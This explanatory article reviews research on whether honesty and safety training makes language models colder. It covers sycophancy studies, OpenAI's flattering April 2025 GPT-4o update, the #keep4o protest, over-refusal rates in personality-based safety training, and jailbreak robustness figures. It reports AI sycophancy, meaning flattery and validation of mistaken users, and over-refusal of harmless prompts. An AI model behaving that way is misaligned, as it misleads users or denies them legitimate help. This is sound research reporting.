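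The link is modest, as a correlation of .34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in perceived empathy. Some of it may also reflect enthusiasm, because the more agreeable chatbots seemed more excited too. The published correlations allow a rough adjustment for this:

$$r_{AE \cdot X} = \frac{r_{AE} - r_{AX}\, r_{EX}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AX}^2)(1 - r_{EX}^2)}}$$

Agreement and excitement correlated at .26 in the first study and .37 in the second, so controlling for excitement lowers the link between agreement and perceived empathy, to about .26 in the first study and .21 in the second. An assistant that disagrees but stays enthusiastic might keep much of its apparent empathy.

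Replacing agreement with obsequiousness, and excitement with agreement, in the same formula gives −.16 and −.28. Among chatbots that agreed equally often, the more flattering ones seemed slightly less empathetic. Removing flattery alone might even make a model seem warmer.

These correlations can't establish cause, because the chatbots differed in several ways at once. None of them was instructed to disagree as kindly as possible. The items also don't distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a user who is right. The participants were reading other people's conversations, and someone whose own plan has just been criticised might judge the critic more harshly than an onlooker would, or might appreciate the help more.

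### Warmth after honesty training

Few developers or researchers have published measurements of warmth after training for honesty. The experiments by Shi and colleagues come closest. Their adaptive training on chat data, which included firm answers to mistaken users, lowered all three models' empathy scores. Training on the same conversations with no change of tone lowered the scores even more, so firmness may not have caused the drop.

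| Model | Honesty, neutral | Honesty, adaptive | Empathy, neutral | Empathy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.70 | 3.25 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 3.04 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 3.19 | 3.32 |

The adaptive models were more honest than the neutral versions and slightly more empathetic. The empathy gains were only 0.11 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and GPT-4o did the scoring, but the training as a whole did not make models colder than the control.

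The smaller, closely matched dataset had no neutral control. After adaptive training on it, all three models resisted users' opinions more often. The share of prompts on which they did so rose from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% for Qwen3 and from 4.3% to 5.6% for DeepSeek. Empathy scores rose from 3.47 to 3.57 for Llama and from 3.55 to 3.58 for DeepSeek, but fell from 3.95 to 3.69 for Qwen3. Firm corrections probably didn't cause that fall, because Qwen3's score fell further, to 3.56, when every training answer was warm.

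Neither experiment isolates the effect of training for honesty, since both adaptive datasets also taught warmth toward people seeking support. In the smaller dataset, examples of this warmth made up 16.7% of the data, slightly more than the firm corrections. These examples could have hidden a loss of warmth that the corrections alone would have caused. All of these models also remained highly sycophantic, so the results provide little evidence about how warm a model would be if it corrected people whenever it should.

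Evidence from commercial models suggests that training a model to disagree more can make it less friendly. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic describes starting its models partway through real conversations in which older versions of Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had emphasised pushback in training Haiku, found that it could feel excessive to users, and reduced it in Opus. The company thinks the results reflect a tradeoff between friendliness and sycophancy.

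The post gives no warmth scores, and the three models differ in more ways than how they were trained to push back. The tradeoff also seems limited to this difficult test. In simulated conversations that did not start from an older model's mistakes, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 could therefore push back less than Haiku and still be much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1.

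The same post contains some evidence that honesty and empathy can improve together. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to the newer models' ability to acknowledge users' beliefs empathetically without reinforcing them.

Anthropic later added training on relationship conversations, and the rate of sycophancy in that area halved between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, measured on conversations where earlier models had gone wrong. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Opus 4.7 answered that the texts were not clingy, but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply is honest and pays close attention to the person. Anthropic did not report how warm users found such replies, and it says it can't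 tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

None of these reports measured role-play or fiction after honesty training, so there is no direct evidence that it makes villains less convincing. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on curt corrections, a second on the same corrections worded kindly, and a third on similar conversations that need no correction. People would then rate the models' warmth, including in conversations where the user is right. If a model has become colder even in those conversations, the need to disagree can't be the reason. The same models could also play a con man, to test whether learning not to deceive users makes a model worse at portraying deceptive characters.

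## What users prefer, and what they missed when GPT-4o was replaced

Developers often judge a model's tone by user ratings, but people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A model that becomes more honest may therefore get lower ratings even if its tone stays the same.

Sharma and colleagues reported early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In the kind of human judgments that developers use for preference training, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Although the language models of 2023 are long out of date, human raters have presumably changed much less.

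In later experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how about 1,600 people reacted to advice about conflicts with others. Some of them discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Sycophantic advice left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated it as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

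In the study by Rehani and colleagues, agreement did not increase onlookers' trust, so people taking part in a conversation may rate agreement more highly than outsiders do.

### How honesty can lower ratings

Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. If a developer trains a model to agree less often with mistaken users, the share of all answers that users approve of falls by

$$F = q \, d \, (a - c)$$

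Here *q* is the share of conversations in which the user is mistaken, and *d* is the drop in how often the model agrees with those users. The share of mistaken users who approve of the answer is *a* when the model agrees with them and *c* when it corrects them.

Suppose users are mistaken in 20% of conversations, and 90% of them approve when the model agrees but only 60% when it corrects them. The old model agrees with half of these users and corrects the rest, and the new one corrects them all. Overall approval falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points. If 90% of users approve in the other conversations, it falls from 87% to 84%.

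The new model could be just as friendly as the old one. If it worded its corrections more kindly, and 75% of mistaken users then approved of them, overall approval would return to 87%. A colder tone would probably lower approval in the other 80% of conversations too.

A single overall score can't separate the two causes. It is also a poor training target, because a model can raise its score by going back to agreeing with mistaken users.

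### The update that testers liked

OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The company did not say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

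Before the release, the new version did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it followed the users' opinion over the testers'.

Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it started to withdraw the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The experiments on advice suggest that people can like each flattering answer when they get it and still be worse off after a month of them.

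OpenAI then returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o. So the model that users fought to keep that August was not the April update, although it may still have been more agreeable than GPT-5, its successor.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. It gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out the next day in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Anyone who reopened a conversation with GPT-4o got replies from GPT-5 instead.

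OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), gives several reasons why the new model might have seemed less friendly. OpenAI had trained it not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead it to do so. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI warned that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction.

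GPT-5 also had a different style. It was "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and used fewer emojis. A model doesn't need to use fewer emojis to be honest, so some of the changes users noticed weren't necessarily related to safety. GPT-5 differed in many other ways too, including new safety training and a system that automatically chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

Users protested immediately when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. One Reddit user, quoted by Willison, relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. On 8 August Sam Altman announced on Reddit that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. By 12 August all paying users could choose it, and Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed it again.

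Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on. He told reporters that month that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with a model, which are one-sided attachments like those some fans form with celebrities. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports the remark but gives no figure.

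According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 to make its personality warmer, but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o's. In a description quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company said it had added small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

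If those tests were sound, OpenAI could make GPT-5 at least a little less cold by changing its style, without making it less honest. The evidence is thin because the company called the changes subtle and gave no scores for warmth. A test for false agreement alone would also miss unearned praise, such as "Good question".

### Rerouted conversations and retirement

The rerouting that angered GPT-4o users began in September 2025. At the start of that month, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

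Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics" and switched models message by message. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active only if they asked. A user could therefore get three replies from GPT-4o about a bad week at work, mention feeling hopeless, and get the fourth reply from a model with a different manner.

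On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to respond better to distress, and began sending many of the rerouted conversations to it. The company said GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as the reasoning model. The update may have made the switch less jarring, but OpenAI published no measurements of how it felt to users.

Later in October, OpenAI added a section to its rulebook on respecting people's ties to the real world. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. This rule affects warmth more directly than most safety rules do. A model that follows it might avoid saying "I'll always be here for you", even though that reply contains no dangerous information and doesn't contradict any fact the user has stated. For someone who wants a devoted companion, better wording can only soften that loss, because the rule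 is meant to discourage emotional reliance.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It also promised to keep working to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

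According to the announcement, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many wanted it, because free users couldn't select it. It might also represent several hundred thousand people, since Willison put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million a week in August 2025. Still, it suggests that most users either accepted the newer models or didn't care enough to switch back.

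OpenAI kept changing the tone of its models around the time of the retirement. A week before the announcement, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the model's hidden instructions. Three days before GPT-4o was retired, another update made GPT-5.2's replies "more measured and grounded". In March, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends. People who compared GPT-4o with "the new model" in January were therefore describing a different replacement from those who did so in March.

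Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT completely. According to Fortune (2026), some users tried to set up their own version through the API, which lets programmers connect directly to OpenAI's models.

### What the protesters wrote

The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and labelled all of them.

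About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool for work, and 6% expressed both. The researchers could assign a theme to only 611 posts, and about two-thirds of those expressed attachment.

Some complaints were about creativity or choice rather than feelings. One user called both GPT-4o and o3 much more creative than GPT-5. OpenAI had trained o3 with the older, blunter style of refusal, so this user at least was not missing a model with gentler safety training. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

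According to The Decoder, Lai's study also found that posts describing the change as forced on users were more likely to contain demands for rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to express grief. The rate of grief and attachment was 13.6% in posts with little or no language of coercion, 17.1% at a middle level and 12.9% at the highest. These rates come from an automatic word search, which is why they are lower than the 27% that human readers found. Anger at OpenAI's methods and sadness about the model seem to have been partly separate, and a warmer GPT-5 would have addressed only the sadness.

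A much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), followed in August 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort them into categories Wu had defined. The model found a reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 posts and could assign up to two reasons per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
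|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

The second row is closest to the complaint that newer models lack empathy, since it includes posts about naturalness, understanding of context and empathy. It covers about 12% of the posts that were clear enough to classify. The most common reason concerned users' relationship with GPT-4o, which a new model could break even if its replies were equally kind.

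Wu also found 27,560 posts with a specific demand. In 46% of them, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 21%, they opposed changes to how the model behaved, including rerouting, safety mechanisms and other restrictions. Safety measures were a substantial grievance but not the main one. The 21% also includes complaints about changes unrelated to safety, so the share of posts in which people blamed safety is probably smaller.

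These figures are provisional. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on 200 posts, using one human reader and five language models. The reader's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six reasons in the table, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands.

Attachment to GPT-4o also seems to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from the two days after GPT-5's launch. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. More than 90% of the posts came from X, so the gap could also reflect who uses X in each language.

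Naito's English figure is well above Lai's 27%, although both studies cover the same week. Naito used different search terms and put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. The share of posts that "express attachment" depends a good deal on such decisions.

None of these studies can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users, because people who felt strongly were more likely to post. If *u* is the share of users who were attached to GPT-4o and *p* is the share of posts that express attachment, then

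$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k \, \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where *k* is how many times as many posts the average attached user wrote as the average user who wasn't attached. Lai's *p* is 0.27. If *k* were 1, then 27% of users would have been attached, but if *k* were 37, the share would be only 1%. Nobody knows *k*, though it is probably large. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts wrote almost ten posts each.

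### Testing whether empathy fell

The posts record how people felt about the change, but not whether GPT-5's replies were less empathetic. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. The topics included a recent bereavement, panic attacks, a user falling in love with the assistant and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm.

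The user's side of each conversation was a fixed script of ten messages. Keeman and Keeman ran every script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 answers. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier conversation into account.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
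| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Boundaries with the user | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between the models overall. They did differ significantly in the mental health conversations, but GPT-4o scored lowest, the opposite of what the protesters said. It scored 8.80, compared with 8.92 for o4-mini and 8.91 for GPT-5-mini.

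The newer models were better at detecting when someone was in danger. When the 17-year-old described self-harm early in the conversation, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When users felt that GPT-4o simply listened, it may sometimes have missed a warning sign.

The decline in advice safety is more surprising, since people who find new models evasive might have expected the reverse. A model scores higher when it stays within its competence, for example by sending someone to a doctor when they ask whether to stop their medication. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. On this evidence, the newer model intervened more often in a crisis but was also more willing to give advice itself.

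### What the clinical comparison can't show

Chance is unlikely to have hidden a large loss of empathy in these results. If we treat the 70 conversations with each model as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o is

$$(8.83 - 8.73) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.73^2 + 0.63^2}{70}} = 0.10 \pm 0.23$$

The two models' scores have standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.33. The true uncertainty may be greater, because five runs of the same script resemble one another, but a drop of a whole point would be very hard to reconcile with these scores. The more serious doubts are whether the scores measure what users missed and whether the researchers tested the right models.

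All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 9 has little room to score an unusually perceptive one higher. Keeman and Keeman did not compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, although they plan to. They also used EmpathyC, a commercial product from a company the first author founded, which gives them an interest in showing that it detects what users can't.

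Every model also had the same hidden instruction to be supportive and to "be warm, helpful, and honest". The comparison is fair in that sense, but it tests how warm the models can be when told to, rather than by default. If GPT-5-mini is naturally more reserved, the instruction could have hidden that. Many protesters were complaining about ChatGPT's default manner, and ChatGPT has its own hidden instructions and can remember earlier conversations.

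The choice of models is another problem, because most of the protesters were probably comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 or one of its successors, not GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it takes over when users reach their GPT-5 limit.

It's also unclear whether the test used the GPT-4o that people missed. Keeman and Keeman name the model but not the version. According to Wu, the last fixed version that OpenAI offered to programmers dates from November 2024, and the company never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. An undated copy, updated along with ChatGPT's version, was available until 17 February 2026. If Keeman and Keeman used the November 2024 version, they may have tested a model with a different personality from the one people missed.

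Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember a few moments of striking understanding and forget the average. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, so it might have produced more of these moments. But the typical score was 9 out of 10, which left most of the room for variation below 9, so the wider spread could just as easily mean that GPT-4o gave more poor answers. The scores for o4-mini varied even more, and nobody campaigned to save it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is reasonable but makes their theory hard to test.

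Surface style offers a simpler explanation. Keeman and Keeman cite a study by Welivita and Pu in which people rated GPT-4's replies about 31% more empathetic than human-written ones, although GPT-4's relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. OpenAI cut back on flattery and emojis in GPT-5. Users could have felt a real loss of warmth while a judge's scores for validation and emotional understanding stayed the same.

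Suppose someone writes that their dog died this morning. One model answers, "Oh no, I'm so, so sorry 💔 You gave him the best life!" Another answers, "I'm sorry. Losing him this morning must make the house feel very quiet." A clinician might prefer the second reply because it responds to what the person may be feeling, while the first claims something the model can't know. Someone used to the first style could still find the second cold.

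The study doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, since the three models differ in almost everything. Still, GPT-5-mini was much better than GPT-4o at recognising danger, with no measured loss of empathy. This is modest evidence that a model can become more alert to risk without becoming less empathetic, at least when instructed to be warm.

### Grief for a familiar manner

People can also miss a model because they were used to it. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original. Its regular users had learned what to expect from it, and some had told it a lot about themselves. Any replacement would have seemed strange at first, even if an outsider found it equally warm.

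Research on companion apps shows how painful such a change can be. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, September 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, 54,861 posts in all. The updates were the launch of GPT-5 and the February 2023 removal of erotic role-play from Replika, a companion app, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

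The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". Among posts about this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Comparing the same forums before and after each update gives better evidence of a change than collecting protest posts alone. But it doesn't show how many users were affected, because upset users may start posting and contented ones may stop. De Freitas also notes that the researchers analysed language and did not assess anyone's health.

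The Replika update was a safety measure that clearly hurt people. But it removed one kind of conversation, and users could feel rejected even if the chatbot's other replies were as kind as before, so their grief doesn't show how much empathy the chatbot had lost.

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined online communities of people with AI companions and found that users' reactions to losing a companion depended on how far they saw it as human, whether they thought it had a will of its own, and whether the loss seemed final. Two people could therefore react very differently to identical replies from a new model.

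When Soulmate, another companion app, closed, some people tried to recreate their companion on a different service, according to earlier research by Banks that Lai describes. Other users can't separate the companion from the model. For one user in Lai's study, who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," more empathy in GPT-5 would not have brought the companion back.

If the woman whose brother drowned had talked to GPT-4o about him every evening since March, GPT-5 might respond to her guilt just as well and still hurt her because it didn't sound like GPT-4o. A developer who saw only her low rating might conclude that the new model needed more empathy, when a gradual change or a longer period with both models would have helped her more.

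Researchers could separate the two kinds of loss by having regular users of GPT-4o and people new to chatbots rate the same replies without knowing which model wrote them. Let *R* be the regular users' average rating for GPT-4o minus their average for its replacement, and *N* the same difference for the newcomers. Then

$$R = N + (R - N)$$

*N* estimates how much difference in warmth people notice when they aren't used to either model, and *R* − *N* estimates how much familiarity adds. The groups would need to be similar in other ways, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot every day may like effusive replies more than most people do. If *N* were close to zero and *R* were large, newcomers would find the new model about as warm as the old one, and regular users would be missing the style they were used to. A large *N* would support the complaint that the new model is colder, and researchers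 would then need to find out which part of the training caused it.

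## Training for character and safety together

Developers already try to train models for warmth and safety together through character training, which shapes a model's manner and personality along with its values. If warmth and safety were incompatible, a model trained for both would have to fall short on one of them.

Anthropic has written down the character it wants Claude to have. Potkalitsky's *What We Learned When Claude's Soul Document Leaked* quotes a leaked company document that gives Claude "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with" and "directness and confidence in sharing its perspectives". *Listing the virtues from Claude’s “Constitution”*, a forum post, finds a similar mixture in the constitution Anthropic has published for Claude, including honesty, candour, empathy, compassion and tact. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec and also lets users choose a "Friendly"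 style. Neither company has disclosed its full training method.

### How a written character becomes training data

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version of the method and used it to give 11 different characters to each of three small models. The two most relevant here are the "loving" character, which is gentle, validates feelings and offers hopeful support, and the "flourishing" character, which is candid, tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

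For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. One for a humorous character begins "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections". A larger model was given these statements as instructions and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without them. Preference training then taught the small model to favour the larger model's answers. For example, if a user wrote "I've failed my driving test again", the preferred answer for the loving character might start by saying how disheartening that is, while the rejected one might start with a list of practice tips.

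The small model then generated more training data about itself. It answered ten prompts, such as a request for its own biography, 1,000 times each, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts was meant to teach it details that the original statements left out.

To test whether the traits would hold, the researchers told each model to stop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a classifier to check whether the character was still recognisable in the answer. Models given the character only as an instruction often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models mostly kept it. If a "Friendly" setting works by adding an instruction, it may therefore be less stable than a friendly character learned in training.

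In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued from there. The classifier's score for recognising the right character, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after preference training alone and from 0.86 to 0.95 after the full method.

Character training can also change how a refusal sounds. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model replied, "I can't help with that." The loving version also declined, but gently suggested healthier approaches, and the flourishing version offered information about legal alternatives. This is only one example, and Maiya and colleagues did not measure how often each character refused harmful requests, so a loving model might be kinder but refuse them less reliably.

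The researchers did measure which traits each model preferred to express. Llama became more focused on ethics and less sycophantic when trained with the flourishing character, and more contemplative and gentle when trained with the loving one. Training with either character made it less inclined to express traits such as arrogance, so a candid character and a warm one can evidently have a good deal in common.

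The researchers also conclude that neither character reduced general ability, but on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Qwen model's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. Since the candid, flourishing character lowered the score almost as much as the warm, loving one, warmth is unlikely to be the main reason. Gemma's scores rose slightly with both characters. Shi and colleagues likewise concluded that the effects of warmth depend on the task, the model and the training method.

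### Safety from statements about personality

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, July 2026) trained models on personality and measured their safety. It used 66 statements based on personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people" and "I am indifferent to the feelings of others", and taught the model to answer each one with "I do not agree with this statement". The statements concerned agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and none was a harmful request.

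The training made this answer hard to dislodge. Before each round of updates, an algorithm looked for a small change to the model's activations that would make it agree with the bad statement. The model then learned to disagree despite that change. In simplified form, the training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_\theta\big(f(x)+\delta,\, y\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's activations for statement *x*, δ is the disruptive change and ε limits its size. *L* measures how far the model is from giving the desired answer *y*, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.

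After 30 training steps, which took minutes on one processor, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful answers, whether requests were direct or used one of five jailbreak methods. Its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and misconceptions hardly changed.

Mistral-7B, which had much less safety training to begin with, improved less. Harmful answers to direct requests fell from 79% to 33%. Three of the attack methods that had worked at least 74% of the time now worked no more than 3% of the time, but two that manipulate the meaning of a request still worked 25% and 17% of the time. Mistral's score on a general knowledge exam stayed at 61%, while its score for predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 59%.

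The method also made Qwen refuse more harmless requests. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts that sound toxic but aren't, including some about fiction and medicine. For comparison, they used the same kind of adversarial training on 4,947 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Trained on personality statements | 66% |
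| Trained on harmful prompts and refusals | 99% |

The two trained versions were about equally safe, so most of the extra over-refusal in the last row comes from the method. The personality statements still reduced the share of these prompts that Qwen answered from 47% to 34%. The prompts were chosen because models tend to refuse them, so refusal rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

The control experiments leave it unclear whether a kinder character makes a model refuse harmful requests. Training on statements about unrelated traits, such as artistic interests, also reduced harmful answers. So did training the model to reject good traits and accept bad ones. However, these versions lost much more of their general ability, and a badly damaged model may fail to give harmful answers because it fails at most things. At the same level of safety, the original method preserved at least 19%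 more of the model's score on a short knowledge test than any alternative.

The right traits therefore seem to help a model become safe without losing ability, but that isn't evidence that agreeableness itself causes refusal. The model may instead have learned a general habit of saying no, since every training answer was a disagreement. That habit can't be the full explanation, because versions that also learned to agree with good statements became about as safe. Merzouk and colleagues have not yet compared the model's internal directions for disagreement and refusal.

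They also did not test warmth or sycophancy, and agreeableness could easily increase sycophancy. For example, one of the undesirable statements in their pool is "I contradict others", and an assistant that learns to reject that description might be less willing to correct a user.

In a pilot, Cheung and Yang trained Llama on ten sets of conversations, each with a high or low level of one personality trait. The set with disagreeable users produced the safest model, even though disagreeableness looks like the opposite of warmth. The main experiment compared training on conversations with disagreeable users to training on EmpatheticDialogues, a standard collection of conversations about feelings, with 1,431 examples in each set. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

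| Model | Before training | After empathetic conversations | After conversations with disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 36.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.3% | 89.7% | 51.3% |

The two studies don't contradict each other, because in this one the disagreeable characters were the users. The middle column may exaggerate the danger, though, because the test looked only for stock refusal phrases and would count a reply like "Oh no, why would you want to do that?" as a harmful answer.

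### Moving one trait without another

Character training changes many traits at once, so researchers have also looked for ways to change one at a time. According to Maiya and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with a plain-language description of a trait, record the activations it produces and extract a direction, which they call a persona vector. They can use the vector to monitor the trait, or to strengthen or weaken it the way others have pushed models toward or away from sycophancy.

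Whether one trait can move alone depends partly on the angle between the directions. If the angle between warmth and sycophancy is θ, pushing a model a distance α along one moves it along the other by

$$\Delta = \alpha \cos\theta$$

If the directions for two traits are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0, and pushing the model along one doesn't change the other. Ogasawara and colleagues found a similarity of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, so a push along either would also move the model most of that distance along the other.

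Researchers disagree about how independent personality traits are in general. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly independent directions for the five traits in psychology's standard model of personality. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions were correlated, and that forcing them all to be independent made steering much less effective. Similarly, when Ogasawara and colleagues separated warmth from sycophancy, they recovered only part of the lost warmth. The two personality papers derived their directions from different models and questions, so their findings could both be correct.

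Training one trait can change another even when their directions are independent. Cheung and Yang measured the similarity between the directions for warmth and for compliance with harmful requests. Before training, it was 0.85 in Llama but below 0.08 in the other three models. Ordinary warm training made two models more compliant, and at least one of them had started with almost unrelated directions. In Llama, ordinary warm training and the safer alternative both lowered the similarity to about 0.03, so the similarity after training doesn't explain why one was safer.

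Language models appear to represent empathy as a distinct direction in their activations. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports that a simple test of those activations separated empathetic from unempathetic text almost perfectly in all three models tested. Random directions averaged no better than chance, but their scores varied so widely that the test set was probably small.

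Some traits are much harder to change than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, found that steering easily made an 8-billion-parameter model impolite or prone to exaggeration, but could not make it more respectful because it already was. *PERSONA* (2026) found that models strongly resisted becoming self-interested, even when pushed hard, and attributes this to safety training. This is some evidence that safety training contributed to the difficulty models had playing egoists in the role-play experiment, although a general tendency to be helpful could produce the same resistance.

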